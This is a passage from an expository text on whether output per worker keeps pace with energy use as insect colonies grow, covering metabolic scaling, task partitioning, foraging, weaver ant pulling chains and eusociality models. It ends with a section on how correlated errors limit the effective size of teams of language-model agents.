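Low energy use per worker is good for a colony only if output holds up. Suppose a colony of 100 workers uses 100 units of energy and rears 100 young, while a colony of 1,000 uses 560 units, so energy use scales with colony size with an exponent of 0.75. If the larger colony rears 1,000 young, it has saved energy without losing output. If it rears 560, it produces as much per unit of energy as the smaller colony, and its workers are just less busy. If it rears 300, it is less efficient, even though it uses less energy per worker. Whether the larger colony is more efficient therefore depends on the difference between the exponents for output and energy.

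Cao and Dornhaus (2013), in *Larger laboratory colonies consume proportionally less energy*, measured both in laboratory colonies of *Temnothorax rugatulus*, a small ant. Metabolic rate rose as the 0.78 power of colony size, and the number of brood rose as the 0.49 power of the number of workers. For a colony with twice as many workers:

| | Calculation | Relative to the smaller colony |
|---|---|---|
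| Energy per worker | 2^(0.78 − 1) | 0.86 |
| Brood per worker | 2^(0.49 − 1) | 0.70 |
| Brood per unit of energy | 2^(0.49 − 0.78) | 0.82 |

Each worker in the larger colony uses 14% less energy, but the colony has 30% fewer brood per worker, so it has 18% fewer brood per unit of energy. A colony ten times as large as the smaller one would have about half as many brood per unit of energy.

In the calculation, "colony size" in the first exponent means the number of workers. If it meant colony mass, the exponents would not be strictly comparable, but the result would barely change. Larger colonies have fewer brood per worker, so their total mass rises a little more slowly than worker number. If mass rose as the 0.95 power of worker number (an invented value), the energy exponent in terms of workers would be 0.78 × 0.95 = 0.74, and doubling the number of workers would cut brood per unit of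 energy to 0.84 of its original value instead of 0.82.

Part of the energy saving also comes from having fewer brood per worker, since brood respire too. If brood account for a quarter of a small colony's respiration (again an invented figure), a fall in brood per worker to 0.70 of the small colony's level lowers energy use per worker to 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.70 = 0.925 of its level there. That is about half of the observed fall, even if the adults use no less energy.

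Larger *T. rugatulus* colonies look idle rather than efficient on these figures. But brood in the nest is a stock and respiration is a rate, so their ratio measures efficiency only if brood take equally long to develop in small and large colonies. If they took 60 days in the small colony and 50 in the large one, the large colony would replace its brood 1.2 times as fast, and brood per unit of energy would be 0.98 instead of 0.82. This is plausible, since Clouse's wasps developed faster in larger groups. Counting the brood instead of weighing them, or a limit on how many eggs the colony lays, could also have lowered the 0.49, as in some of the studies described earlier.

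### Does output have to fall along with energy use?

Larger animals grow and reproduce more slowly per gram, roughly in step with their metabolism. If colony output scaled the same way, with an exponent of 0.75, a colony ten times as large would produce 44% less per worker. The pooled interval for insects with large colonies extends to a fall of at most 22%, and the average is close to no change.

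Some of this conflict arises because the results make different comparisons. Hou and colleagues compared growth and reproduction across species, while the pooled productivity slope compares colonies of the same species. Output can fall with colony size across species and still stay level within each one, as in the first section's invented pair of species, so the two results about *output* don't contradict each other.

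This doesn't explain the results on energy. In harvester ants and *T. rugatulus*, larger colonies use less energy per gram than smaller colonies of the same species, and the halving experiment found the same pattern within a single colony. So something within species must let energy use per worker fall as colonies grow, while output per worker, on average, does not fall.

A food budget shows that this is possible. Suppose each worker in a colony of 100 brings home 10 units of food a day, and the colony burns 6 and puts 4 into new young. In a colony of 1,000 with b = 0.75, respiration falls to 3.4 units per worker. If output per worker stays at 4, each worker needs to bring in only 7.4 units, 26% less, and the share of food that goes into young rises from 40% to 54%. If workers still brought in 10 units, output per worker would rise by 66%, and the exponent for output would be about 1.22.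 So we would expect an output exponent near 1 if larger colonies saved energy per worker and foraged less as a result.

This agrees with Fewell and Harrison, who report that colonies with hypometric metabolism tend to produce brood with constant or greater efficiency, though their evidence comes from few species and *T. rugatulus* doesn't fit the pattern. The budget is a possible account, not a measurement. The pooled productivity data come largely from the field, while the respirometry data come from fed colonies in boxes, where foragers hardly walk. In the wild, long foraging trips may use up much of the saving, in which case the budget would need more food per worker than it does here.

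Differences in units also make the conflict look bigger than it is. The productivity slopes are mostly based on the number of workers, whereas the metabolic exponents are mostly based on mass. In a species whose workers get heavier as the colony grows, as they do in Tschinkel's fire ants, an exponent of 0.75 on mass is 0.75 × 1.20 = 0.90 on the number of workers. Energy use per worker would then be about 21% lower in a colony with ten times the workers, instead of the 44% lower it would be if the 0.75 applied to the number of workers.

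Porfiri and colleagues favour the superorganism reading, in which the colony rather than the ant is the natural unit, because ants seem to limit their energy use for the benefit of the whole. They contrast colonies with cities, where models predict that the energy used to move people, goods and information rises faster than population, with an exponent of about 7/6. The halving experiment is the best support for treating a colony as a unit, because removing half the ants changed how much energy the rest used. An exponent below 1 is weak evidence by itself. When Ko's fire ants linked their bodies into floating rafts, with no queen or brood, the exponent was 0.80 for the first half hour and then rose to 0.91. Ko and colleagues suggest that small rafts are harder to hold together and that the ants in them are frantic at first. An exponent below 1 can thus come from panic in small groups as well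 as from good organisation in large ones. Colonies also seem to resemble animals only in their energy use, since a colony's production does not generally slow down with size as an animal's does.

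## Studies of workers at work, and models of their coordination

Output per worker can stay level as colonies grow for two reasons. Colony size may have little effect on how workers spend their time, or larger colonies may waste workers' time in some ways and save about as much in others. Both would give a scaling exponent near 1, but the second is less safe to extrapolate, because losses and savings that cancel out at 500 workers may not at 50,000. To tell which explanation is right, biologists have to watch the workers and find out what slows them down and what speeds them up.

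### What slows workers down

Jeanne and colleagues list nine causes that biologists have proposed for falling output per worker. Some amount to a shortage of work. A single queen can lay only so many eggs a day, as the laboratory fire ants showed. Fire ant larvae stimulate the queen to lay, which leads to more larvae, but Tschinkel found that each larva stimulates less laying in a large colony than in a small one, so the supply of brood falls behind the supply of workers.

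Large fire ant colonies also move a greater share of workers from brood care into a reserve, and they raise many large workers, which can make up 70% of the colony's mass and are worse at rearing brood than small ones. Both changes lower brood per worker, but neither is necessarily a waste. Resting workers save energy, and a reserve may help when an enemy attacks or a large food source turns up.

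Conflict over breeding is a clearer loss, because fighting takes time from foraging and building. Sweat bees that start nests together compete over breeding, like the paper wasps described earlier. Allodapine bees (small bees that nest in hollow stems) fight much less, and Jeanne and colleagues suggest this is why their output per female holds up better in groups than sweat bees' does.

If ants keep their larvae in one flat patch and feed them from the edge, a patch with 100 times as many larvae has an edge only ten times as long. Workers then crowd at the edge and get in each other's way, or wait. But a colony can avoid this by spreading its brood over several patches, and Jeanne and colleagues cite later work by Tschinkel against the crowding idea.

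Longer foraging trips could be the most serious drawback of large colonies, because the trips keep getting longer as the colony grows. Suppose each worker needs the food from a fixed area of ground. The colony's foraging area then grows in proportion to the number of workers, N, and the distance to its edge in proportion to √N. With invented numbers, a forager in a colony of 100 walks for 10 minutes and searches for 20 on each trip, so it makes two trips an hour.

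| Workers | Walking | Searching | Trips per forager per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 min | 20 min | 2.0 |
| 400 | 20 min | 20 min | 1.5 |
| 10,000 | 100 min | 20 min | 0.5 |

Between the smallest and largest colony here, total trips rise with colony size to the power of about 0.7. In still larger colonies, where walking takes nearly the whole trip, the exponent would approach 0.5. The pooled field data show no decline in output per worker this steep on average, so most colonies must avoid the problem, perhaps by living where food is richer than they need or by using extra nests as outposts.

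Jeanne and colleagues point out that the biologists who proposed these causes often relied on partial measures of output, so some of the causes may explain a loss of efficiency that did not occur.

### Doing one job instead of several

A bee that nests alone has to leave its nest open to ants and parasites whenever it forages. Suppose it spends 4 hours of a 10-hour day foraging and the rest guarding and working in the nest. If a second bee takes over the nest duties, the first can forage for 9 hours, more than doubling the foraging. Jeanne and colleagues cite work on small bee societies in which total foraging more than doubled in this way. Most of this gain comes from adding the second bee. In several allodapine bees, output per female is highest in groups of two or a few and then levels off or falls, perhaps because the hollow stems they nest in become crowded.

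Workers can specialise further in larger colonies. A worker that repeats a job may get better at it, and Gautrais et al. (2002) add that in a large colony the same kind of work is often concentrated in one place, so workers spend less time walking between jobs. In their model, specialists emerge only once the colony is large enough.

The gain from switching tasks less often runs out quickly. Suppose a job takes 5 minutes and switching to a different kind of job takes another minute. A worker that switches after every job completes 10 an hour. One that switches after every fifth job completes about 11.5, and one that never switches completes 12. Once workers have stopped switching, further colony growth can't save any more switching time.

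Good evidence shows that workers specialise. *Forager specialization and the control of nest repair in Polybia occidentalis Olivier* (O'Donnell and Jeanne, 1990) reports that most foragers in three colonies of this swarming wasp gathered a single material. Those that switched mostly did so between related materials, such as wood pulp and water, both used to build the nest.

Evidence that specialists are more efficient is mixed. Bumble bees that keep to one kind of flower handle it faster and make fewer mistakes, and specialist foragers in several social insects carry bigger loads or rest less. But Anna Dornhaus (2008) found that in one ant species, a worker's specialisation did not predict its efficiency. She and two colleagues later reported that larger colonies of the ant *Temnothorax albipennis* don't have more specialised workers. Experience improves foraging success in some social wasp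 species but not in others.

Even where specialists work faster, their speed may not be what benefits a larger group. In experiments on small colonies of clonal raider ants assembled by researchers, larger groups performed each task at a steadier rate and neglected tasks less often. Jeanne and colleagues note that this may happen independently of any increase in specialisation. With more ants, one is more likely to be near a larva that needs feeding.

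Bumble bee workers vary about tenfold in mass, and larger workers tend to forage while smaller ones nurse. Despite this division of labor, *Bombus impatiens* colonies whose workers varied more in size were no better at controlling the nest's temperature or removing corpses. The range of sizes also narrowed as colonies grew.

### Waiting for a partner

Task partitioning means splitting one job into stages and handing material from one worker to the next. A honey bee returning with nectar finds a receiver bee near the entrance, passes the nectar over and leaves again, while the receiver stores it in a cell. Each bee can then stick to the work it does best, but foragers or receivers often have to wait because the two groups don't arrive in matching numbers.

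Workers in larger groups wait less, for a statistical reason. Suppose n foragers and n receivers each come to the handover area at random times, once an hour on average.

1. The expected number of foragers arriving in an hour is n.
2. For independent random arrivals, the variance of that number is also n, so its standard deviation is √n.
3. As a share of the expected number, the typical fluctuation is √n/n = 1/√n.
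4. The receivers fluctuate by the same amount. The gap between the two groups has variance 2n, so it is larger by a factor of √2, but it shrinks with n in the same way.

The fluctuation is 32% with 10 workers in each group, 10% with 100 and 3% with 1,000. Going from 10 to 100 removes 22 percentage points of mismatch, from 100 to 1,000 about 7, and from 1,000 to 10,000 about 2. The queueing gain therefore levels off, since a colony can at most eliminate the waiting.

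In *Task Partitioning in Insect Societies. I*, Anderson and Ratnieks (1999) simulated foragers handing their loads to receivers, which stored them. Foraging trips averaged 500 time units, with a standard deviation of about 22, and receivers took the same time to store a load. A handover took about 50 units. Every trip succeeded, all workers were equally good, and a worker that arrived when a partner was free began the handover at once.

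| Foragers plus receivers | Fluctuation, 1/√n | Time wasted in the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45% | 2.3% |
| 100 | 14% | 1.25% |
| 1,000 | 4.5% | 0.42% |
| 10,000 | 1.4% | 0.15% |

The fluctuations are higher than those above because n here is half the number in the first column. The waste is much smaller than the mismatch in arrivals because trip lengths in the simulation vary by only about 4%, so arrivals are far from random, and because a mismatch wastes only the short time until the next partner arrives.

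Beyond 100 workers, waste falls by a factor of about 3 with each tenfold increase in colony size, close to the 3.2 that 1/√n predicts. The first tenfold increase reduces waste less because waste has an upper limit. With only one forager and one receiver, the two work in step, and each waits only when its partner's trip runs long. Anderson and Ratnieks calculate this wait as 0.399 × √(500 + 500) = 12.6 time units, or 2.5% of a trip, barely more than in a colony of 10.

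At the larger sizes, Anderson and Ratnieks's figures fit 1/√n better than the roughly exponential decline they describe. An exponential curve through the values at 100 and 1,000 workers would fall to almost zero by 10,000, but the simulation still gave 0.15%.

On these figures, a colony of 10,000 processes only about 2% more nectar per worker than a colony of 10. Anderson and Ratnieks also made trips more variable, with a standard deviation of 16% of the mean, as in real honey bees. The waste was then 7.4% for 10 workers and 0.9% for 1,000, so the larger colony processed about 6% more nectar per worker.

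**Having the wrong ratio of foragers to receivers costs far more than random mismatch, and a larger colony doesn't reduce this cost.** If trips never vary, the average wait for a forager is

(foragers/receivers) × (storing time + handover time) − (foraging time + handover time),

or zero if that is negative. With 60 foragers and 40 receivers, this is 1.5 × 550 − 550 = 275 time units, more than half the length of a trip. Colony size isn't in the formula, so 600 foragers and 400 receivers wait just as long. Even 51 foragers to 49 receivers cost each forager about 22 units, when random mismatch in a balanced colony of 100 costs only about 6.

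Very small groups can have trouble matching the best ratio because workers come in whole numbers. If the best split is half and half, five workers have to divide into three and two, which is the 60:40 case again. With 51 workers, the nearest split is 26 to 25, and the wait falls to 22 units. So a small group gains from growing partly because it can get closer to the right ratio, unless its workers divide their time between the two jobs.

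When conditions change, waiting times increase more in large colonies. In a simulation, Anderson and Ratnieks lengthened foraging trips from 500 to 510 time units, as might happen when flowers become scarcer. The average wait rose by 0.7 units in a colony of 10 and by 3.0 units in a colony of 1,000, though the larger colony still wasted less time overall. In a separate simulation by Anderson, workers changed jobs whenever they had waited longer than a set time. This kept a suitable ratio of workers between jobs as conditions fluctuated, almost regardless of what the set time was. Ratnieks and Anderson (1999), in *Task partitioning in insect societies. II*, report that honey bees and *Polybia* wasps use such delays, which indicate which group is short of workers, in recruiting more workers.

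The model leaves out the forager's search for a receiver. In a honey bee hive the handover area is large and crowded, and a forager usually touches several bees with its antennae before it finds a receiver. Anderson and Ratnieks think this search is unlikely to depend on colony size, so it would add to the waste in large and small colonies alike.

### Polybia wasps repairing their nests

The best test with real insects is of the wasp *Polybia occidentalis*. Some workers collect water, others collect wood pulp, and a third group builds with both materials. In a 1986 study, Robert Jeanne compared the time colonies took to do a standard amount of building. Jeanne and colleagues report that colonies averaging 512 adults needed 57% as much time as colonies averaging 32.

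Most of the time saved was at the nest, where workers hand over materials. Workers in the large colonies spent 45% less time on these tasks, but only 11% less on collecting water and pulp, which involves no handover. The 45% probably includes more than waiting time. If the colonies did only these two kinds of work, the tasks at the nest would have to take up about 94% of the small colonies' time to produce the overall saving of 43%.

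Anderson and Ratnieks quote the time a pulp forager took to find a builder and unload as 16.1 seconds in colonies of fewer than 50 wasps and 6.7 seconds in colonies of more than 350. If the wait for a builder is proportional to 1/√n, where n is colony size, and the size classes averaged 32 and 512 wasps, waits in the larger colonies should be a quarter as long. Unloading should take the same time in both. The two observations fit if unloading takes about 3.6 seconds and the wait falls from 12.5 to 3.1 seconds. This shows only that the numbers are plausible, because almost any rule would fit two observations with two unknowns. Testing the rule would take measurements at several colony sizes, with unloading timed separately.

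The 43% saving is far more than the few percent in the simulation. Small *Polybia* colonies have only a few pulp foragers, so the whole-number problem is severe, and each pulp load supplies several builders, so one late forager can hold them all up. Foragers often gave builders only part of the pulp and built with the rest themselves, as one would expect if waiting wasted a lot of time. One colony of 14 females did worse, because its foragers kept returning with loads much bigger than the builders could handle and then waited a very long time to unload. It would probably have done better if each wasp had collected pulp and built for itself, but the species seems unable to go back to that.

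The study compares colonies at the two ends of a range, so it gives little evidence of how the saving is spread between colony sizes of 32 and 512, and none about larger colonies. It also measures building, which is only one of a colony's outputs. Larger *Polybia* colonies rear brood faster, but Jeanne and colleagues say that nobody has determined how much of this comes from the time workers save. They say there is "sparse" evidence that gains in how workers perform or coordinate their tasks raise whole-colony output per head in larger colonies, and this study is their main example. The experiments on newly founded *Polybia* colonies don't supply the missing evidence, since the later ones found no effect of swarm size on output per wasp.

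### Methods that need a minimum number of workers

Some ways of organising work become possible only above a certain colony size. The clearest case is the Pharaoh's ant, which marks routes to food with a scent. *Phase transition between disordered and ordered foraging in Pharaoh's ants* (Beekman, Sumpter and Ratnieks, 2001) showed that small colonies forage in a disorganised way and larger ones follow scent trails. Jeanne and colleagues put the change at 600 to 700 workers.

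Such a sharp change makes sense if the scent evaporates. Suppose a mark lasts 10 minutes and each worker passes a given point on the route at random, on average once every 100 hours. In a colony of 300, an ant passes about every 20 minutes, and the mark has usually gone before the next one arrives. In a colony of 600, an ant passes about every 10 minutes, often in time to follow the mark and renew it. (I chose these numbers to put the change at 600.) Above that size, each ant that follows the trail strengthens it and attracts others, so trail-following becomes common over a small range of colony sizes. Output per worker could then jump, and a scaling exponent fitted across the jump would overstate the gain from growth on either side of it.

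Other species reorganise at very different sizes:

| Insect | In smaller colonies | In larger colonies |
|---|---|---|
| Ant *Ectatomma ruidum* | Below 16 workers, hunters carry home their own prey | From 21 workers, some ants sting prey and others carry it |
| Two yellowjacket wasps | Foragers rarely hand over nectar and prey | Foragers usually hand them over |
| Ant *Formica cunicularia* | At about 100 workers, each forager collects honeydew and carries it home | At about 1,000, workers specialise in collecting it, guarding the aphids or scouting |

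In a related ant, *Formica lugubris*, colonies of about 100,000 add transporters, workers that only carry honeydew home. Jeanne and colleagues think this probably makes collection more efficient, but they give no measurements of output before and after the change.

Leafcutter ants show how to calculate whether a method pays. In most colonies each forager climbs a tree, cuts a piece of leaf and carries it home. In some, a few ants stay in the canopy and drop pieces for others to collect, and many pieces get lost. Let c be the cost of cutting and dropping a piece, t the cost of climbing up and down, and f the fraction of pieces that ants recover. Carrying costs c + t per piece, and dropping costs c/f per recovered piece. Dropping is cheaper when c/f < c + t, which rearranges to

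f/(1 − f) > c/t

In the one population where researchers measured it, ants recovered about half of the pieces they dropped, so dropping them saved energy as long as cutting a piece took less energy than the climb. If a small colony recovered only a tenth, cutting would have to take less than a ninth of the energy of the climb. Nobody has measured how much energy cutting and climbing take, or tested whether small colonies recover a smaller share. Jeanne and colleagues suggest that dropping pieces may require colonies of hundreds of thousands of ants.

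Comparisons between species show a similar trend in communication. Beckers, Goss et al., in *Colony size, communication and ant foraging strategy*, found that ant species with small colonies tend to recruit slowly, with one ant leading one or a few others, while species with large colonies use scent trails that can recruit many ants at once. Flanagan, Letendre et al. (2012), in *Quantifying the Effect of Colony Size and Food Distribution*, tested whether larger colonies are better at exploiting rich patches of food, using three species of harvester ant with very different numbers of foragers. All three collected seeds faster from large piles than from scattered seeds, but the species with larger colonies gained no more from the piles than the others.

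Recruitment can also be too strong. In the model in *Finite Population Effects on Optimal Communication for Social Foragers* (Kim, Mori and Plotkin, 2023), foragers that find food recruit others with some probability, and foragers at the same site interfere with each other. In a colony of finite size, foraging efficiency tapers off at high levels of recruitment. Bees and ants also use signals that discourage nestmates from going to a site. In the model in *Negative feedback may suppress variation to improve collective foraging performance* (Reina and Marshall, 2022), these signals reduce random departures from the best distribution of foragers over sites in small colonies. Larger colonies have smaller departures even without the signals, much as they have less random waiting, so small colonies have the most to gain from them.

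### Weaver ants and rope-pullers

In the late 19th century, the French engineer Max Ringelmann had students pull on a rope and measured the force. Adding students increased the total force but lowered the average per student, a pattern known as the Ringelmann effect. Open Forum's *Teamwork makes the dream work* (2025), written by two of the biologists behind a recent ant experiment, attributes it to the difficulty of coordinating a larger team and to "social loafing", in which people try less hard when nobody can tell how much each contributes.

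Weaver ants fold living leaves into nests by forming chains that pull on the leaf's edge, each ant gripping the waist of the one in front with its jaws. Researchers had ants pull on a paper leaf attached to a force meter and measured the total force as ants joined and left. *Superefficient teamwork in weaver ants* (2025) reports that the average force per ant almost doubled as team size increased, although the researchers had expected the Ringelmann effect, in which force per individual falls as a team grows. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Weaver Ants Use Teamwork to Become ‘Superefficient’*, an ant pulled almost 60 times its body weight on average, and more than 100 times in a team of 15. If force per ant doubled between one ant and 15, total force would grow as team size to the power of about 1.26.

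The researchers' explanation, which they call a force ratchet, starts from the fact that an ant pulling alone is limited by its grip on the ground, since it slips before it can pull any harder. In a chain, the work seems to divide:

1. Ants at the front and in the middle crouch and pull actively.
2. Ants at the rear stretch out their hind legs and brace themselves, which adds grip.
3. When the pullers gain a little, the ants behind them hold the extra tension, so the leaf can't pull back.
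4. The pullers can then add more force on top of what the chain already holds.

An example with invented numbers shows why force per ant would rise with chain length. Suppose an ant can pull with 50 units of force or hold against 110 when braced, and each chain has three pullers while the rest brace. A chain of three produces 150 units, or 50 per ant. A chain of six produces 150 + 330 = 480, or 80 per ant, and a chain of twelve produces 1,140, or 95 per ant. Force per ant can never exceed 110, so on this account the advantage of longer chains levels off as well.

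A ratchet would also remove the coordination problem of people pulling a rope, who lose force if they don't all pull at the same moment. Braced ants would hold what the pullers have gained, so they wouldn't need to pull in unison.

The measurements are better supported than the proposed mechanism. Rear ants stood differently from front ants, as *Tiny ants crack the secret to perfect teamwork* (Max Planck Institute of Animal Behavior, 2025) also describes, and one long chain pulled better than several short ones. But Open Forum calls the model speculative and proposes testing it by changing the slipperiness of the ground or the weight of the leaf. *Many ants make light work*, a thesis on weaver ant pulling teams, reports that ants add extra force per team member only "in some circumstances". Weaver ants also have unusually sticky feet, so other ants may not gain in this way. When researchers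 pulled apart balls of linked fire ants, larger balls offered less resistance per ant, which is the Ringelmann pattern.

The experiment is about teams within a colony. A colony with ten times as many workers will probably form more chains rather than chains ten times as long, so its output could be exactly proportional to its size even if the force in each chain isn't proportional to the chain's length.

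### A steadier supply of food

Wenzel and Pickering argued that groups get an automatic benefit from averaging the luck of many foragers. As with output per wasp in the swarms described earlier, the spread in the average falls with the square root of group size, from σ (the standard deviation of one forager's daily haul) to σ/√n in a group of n. (Jeanne and colleagues note that the central limit theorem, which the argument is named after, is strictly about the shape of the distribution and not its spread.)

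A steady food supply matters because larvae die if they don't get enough. Suppose each forager brings home an average of 10 units of food a day, with a standard deviation of 6 and a roughly normal distribution, and the brood needs 8 units a day per forager.

| Foragers | Standard deviation of the average | Chance of a shortage on a given day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 37% |
| 4 | 3.0 | 25% |
| 16 | 1.5 | 9% |
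| 100 | 0.6 | 0.04% |

This could explain why insects live in groups even when each member brings home less. If foragers in groups averaged 9 units each, a group of 4 would run short exactly as often as a lone forager averaging 10, and a group of 16 would run short less often (on 25% of days rather than 37%). Stevens, Hogendoorn and Schwarz present evidence for this argument from a social allodapine bee in *Evolution of sociality by natural selection on variances in reproductive fitness* (2007). They used total brood weight to measure how much food a colony had gathered.

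The benefit is less universal than Wenzel and Pickering claimed, because it reverses when food is poor. If the brood needs 12 units per forager and the average is still 10, a lone forager meets the need on 37% of days and a group of 16 does so on only 9%, because the lone forager is more likely to have an exceptionally good day.

The calculation also assumes that foragers' luck is independent. But food often comes in clumps, and nestmates search the same ground in the same weather. If the correlation between any two foragers' hauls is ρ, the variance of the group's average is σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n), which never falls below ρσ² however large the group. With ρ = 0.2, a group of 100 runs short on 23% of days, rather than the 0.04% calculated for independent foragers, because its average haul varies about as much as that of five independent foragers.

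Poethke and Liebig, in *Risk-sensitive foraging and the evolution of cooperative breeding and reproductive skew*, give another reason to doubt the argument. In many groups a few members do most of the breeding, so a steady supply for the group doesn't mean a steady supply for each member.

### Is it risky to raise workers first?

A queen that raises workers before reproductives may die before producing any reproductives. In a 2015 model by Fu, Kocher and Nowak, this risk makes it hard for eusociality (living in groups with non-breeding workers) to evolve. In one of their examples, eusocial lineages were more likely to die out than solitary ones under about half of the conditions examined, even though a group of three was 20 times as productive as a lone female. Field and Toyoizumi (2019) dispute this in *The evolution of eusociality*, and show that the result depends on two assumptions about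 how groups work.

In the 2015 model, workers add nothing until the group reaches a threshold size, and the whole group fails if the queen dies. Field and Toyoizumi illustrate it with a threshold of three and a lone female that produces 0.12 offspring per unit of time and dies at a rate of 0.1. The chance that she produces an offspring before she dies is 0.12/(0.12 + 0.1) = 55%. If all her offspring stay, the chance of getting two workers is 0.55², or 30%. So 70% of such queens die before the group reaches three, and any worker they produced has added nothing, while every offspring of a solitary female can leave and breed.

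Field and Toyoizumi changed two assumptions of the earlier model to match what biologists observe in bees and wasps without specialised castes. In their version, a worker takes over the nest if the queen dies, and each worker adds to output from the start, so the birth rate rises from 0.12 with no workers to 0.285 with one and 0.45 with two. They also added worker deaths, which make group living less advantageous. With all three changes, the eusocial lineage has a lower risk of extinction than the solitary one, whatever share of the offspring stay to help. In their example, either of the first two changes alone was enough to remove the eusocial lineage's disadvantage.

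Their correction about the threshold is convincing. In the five species for which they plot data, output rises with the first helper or two, often in a roughly straight line. But the conclusion still depends on output per worker. In their example, a worker adds 0.165 to the birth rate, more than the 0.12 it would produce alone. When they lower the worker's contribution below 0.12, the solitary strategy does better. The model therefore shifts the question from whether eusociality is inherently risky to whether an added worker produces at least as much as it would alone, which is what nest counts and experiments were meant to test.

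For species with specialised castes, such as honey bees and many ants, Field and Toyoizumi consider birth rates that level off as the group grows. How well large groups then do depends on whether offspring still stay to help once extra help is no longer useful. If they leave at that point, the levelling off does the colony little harm. There is some evidence that they do leave, mainly in species with large colonies. In the one experiment on a species without specialised castes, group size did not affect whether offspring stayed.

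## Experiments on teams of AI agents

Researchers add AI agents to a job in two ways. They can give every agent the same question and combine the answers, in which case an extra agent helps only if it notices something the others missed. Or they can divide one task among the agents, so that an extra agent does work the others would otherwise have to do, as an extra forager does in a colony.

A team can't be right more than 100% of the time, so the gains from putting more agents on one question always level off. It matters whether this happens at three agents or at three thousand. When agents divide a task, their total output has no such limit because the task can be any size, but they have to coordinate.

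### How many independent agents a team is worth

If each agent gets a yes-or-no question right 60% of the time and the agents make their mistakes independently, a majority vote of 11 agents is right about 75% of the time, and a vote of 101 about 98%. But copies of one language model tend to make the same mistakes, and voting can't correct a mistake that most of the voters share.

The **effective team size** is the number of independent agents whose evidence would equal that of N correlated ones. Its formula follows from the earlier one for foragers that search the same ground. With a correlation of ρ between any two agents' answers, the average of N answers has variance σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/N). The average of N_eff independent answers has variance σ²/N_eff. Setting the two equal gives

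N_eff = N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.2, 10 agents count as 3.6 independent ones and 100 count as 4.8. The count never exceeds 5, because the formula approaches 1/ρ as N grows. The eleventh agent adds about 0.1 of an independent agent, and the hundred-and-first adds about 0.002. For ρ = 0.2 the formula simplifies to 5N/(N + 4), which has the same shape as the ceiling curve in the first section but reaches half its ceiling with only four agents.

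### A scaling law for teams of copies

Correlation may also change as a team grows. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, allow for this with a power law, ρ = cN^(−β). (The title refers to the falling force per person in rope-pulling teams.) Putting this into the formula above gives

N_eff = N/(1 + c(N − 1)N^(−β))

The constant c sets how correlated the agents are to begin with, and β sets how quickly the correlation falls as the team grows. There are three regimes, shown here for c = 0.5:

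| Regime | 10 agents | 100 agents | 1,000 agents | In very large teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0: hard ceiling | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | Never exceeds 1/c |
| β = 0.25: sublinear | 2.8 | 6.0 | 11 | Grows as N^β/c |
| β = 1: linear | 6.9 | 67 | 667 | Proportional to N |

The sublinear regime covers every β between 0 and 1. Effective team size has no ceiling in this regime, but with β = 0.25, using ten times as many agents eventually multiplies it by only 1.8.

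Bertalanič and Fortuna measured c and β in teams of up to 30 copies of Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model, meaning that its developer publishes its roughly 7 billion trained parameters. Each agent first answered alone, then revised its answer over two more rounds. During those rounds, it saw its teammates' answers in the debate condition, only its own previous answer in the self-correction condition, and answers to unrelated questions in the placebo condition.

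The table gives the effective size of a team of 30, calculated from the fitted constants. The last column is for debating teams that mix three models of similar size from different developers.

| Questions | Debate | Self-correction | Debate, three models mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Hard (four-choice, university subjects) | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| GPQA (four-choice, graduate science) | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
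| GSM-Hard (arithmetic word problems, open answer) | 1.8 | 5.8 | 2.7 |

Thirty debating copies were equivalent to 1.2 to 1.8 independent agents. On open-ended arithmetic, thirty copies that didn't see each other's answers were equivalent to about 6. Debate lowers the number because agents that read their teammates' answers tend to adopt the most common one.

These figures measure how diverse the answers are, not how much useful evidence they provide. Bertalanič and Fortuna calculate diversity as 2 to the power of the entropy of the team's answers. If 30 agents split evenly between two answers, the result is 2, and if they all agree, it is 1. With four answers to choose from, it can't exceed 4, however independent the agents are. The two multiple-choice tests were therefore bound to have a ceiling, just as a fixed supply of larvae set one for Michael Brian's ants.

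An effective team size near 1 can also be a good sign, since a team whose members all answer correctly scores 1. Qwen3-8B, a model that reasons at length before it answers, got 87% of the MMLU-Hard questions right by itself, and five debating copies of it had an effective team size of 1.02. Part of that agreement surely comes from copies that would have answered correctly alone, rather than from conformity.

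The more varied answers in arithmetic did not make the teams more accurate either. When Bertalanič and Fortuna measured the correlation between agents being *right*, every condition had a hard ceiling, including self-correction. A team can produce many different wrong numbers without having more evidence about the correct one. Accuracy started at about 10% and rose by 18 points with self-correction and 16 points with debate. The placebo teams had almost the same c and β as the self-correcting ones. So in teams of copies, the gain that people usually credit to debate seems to come from getting a second try.

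The law fits the data with an R² above 0.97 in all 44 combinations of model, task and condition, but this overstates how well it fits the effective team size. The researchers fitted the ratio N_eff/N, which falls roughly as 1/N for any team whose effective size is near a ceiling. Teams of 30 with effective sizes of 1.2 and 1.8 have ratios of 0.04 and 0.06, so a curve can miss the effective size by a third and still fit the ratio well.

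Their better test was to fit the law to teams of two, three and five and use it to predict the results of teams of 7 to 30. The average error was between 5% and 12% for three model families, compared with more than 30% for a simple power law. For two of the families, a constant correlation predicted almost as well. Nobody has tested the law's predictions for teams of thousands.

Bertalanič and Fortuna also model how debate raises correlation. In their model, an agent that disagrees with the most common answer has a chance α of adopting it for each teammate it sees giving that answer. With k visible teammates, a fraction (1 − α)^k of the disagreement survives one round, and (1 − α)^(kτ) survives τ rounds. Only the product kτ matters, so seeing two teammates for six rounds should have the same effect as seeing four for three. In teams of ten on the arithmetic problems, agreement was 0.66 in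 one of these arrangements and 0.69 in the other. Agents that see fewer teammates therefore conform more slowly, but extra rounds of debate offset this.

### Having the right answer and finding it

Agents that never communicate can still be highly correlated. Bertalanič and Fortuna's fit for agents that answered separately gives c = 0.93 on MMLU-Hard, although they write that independent sampling has a correlation of zero by construction. Their later paper, *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026), explains that some questions are harder for a given model than others, so all its copies tend to fail on the same ones. If p is the chance that one copy gets a particular question right, the correlation is the variance of p across questions divided by m(1 − m), where m is the average of p.

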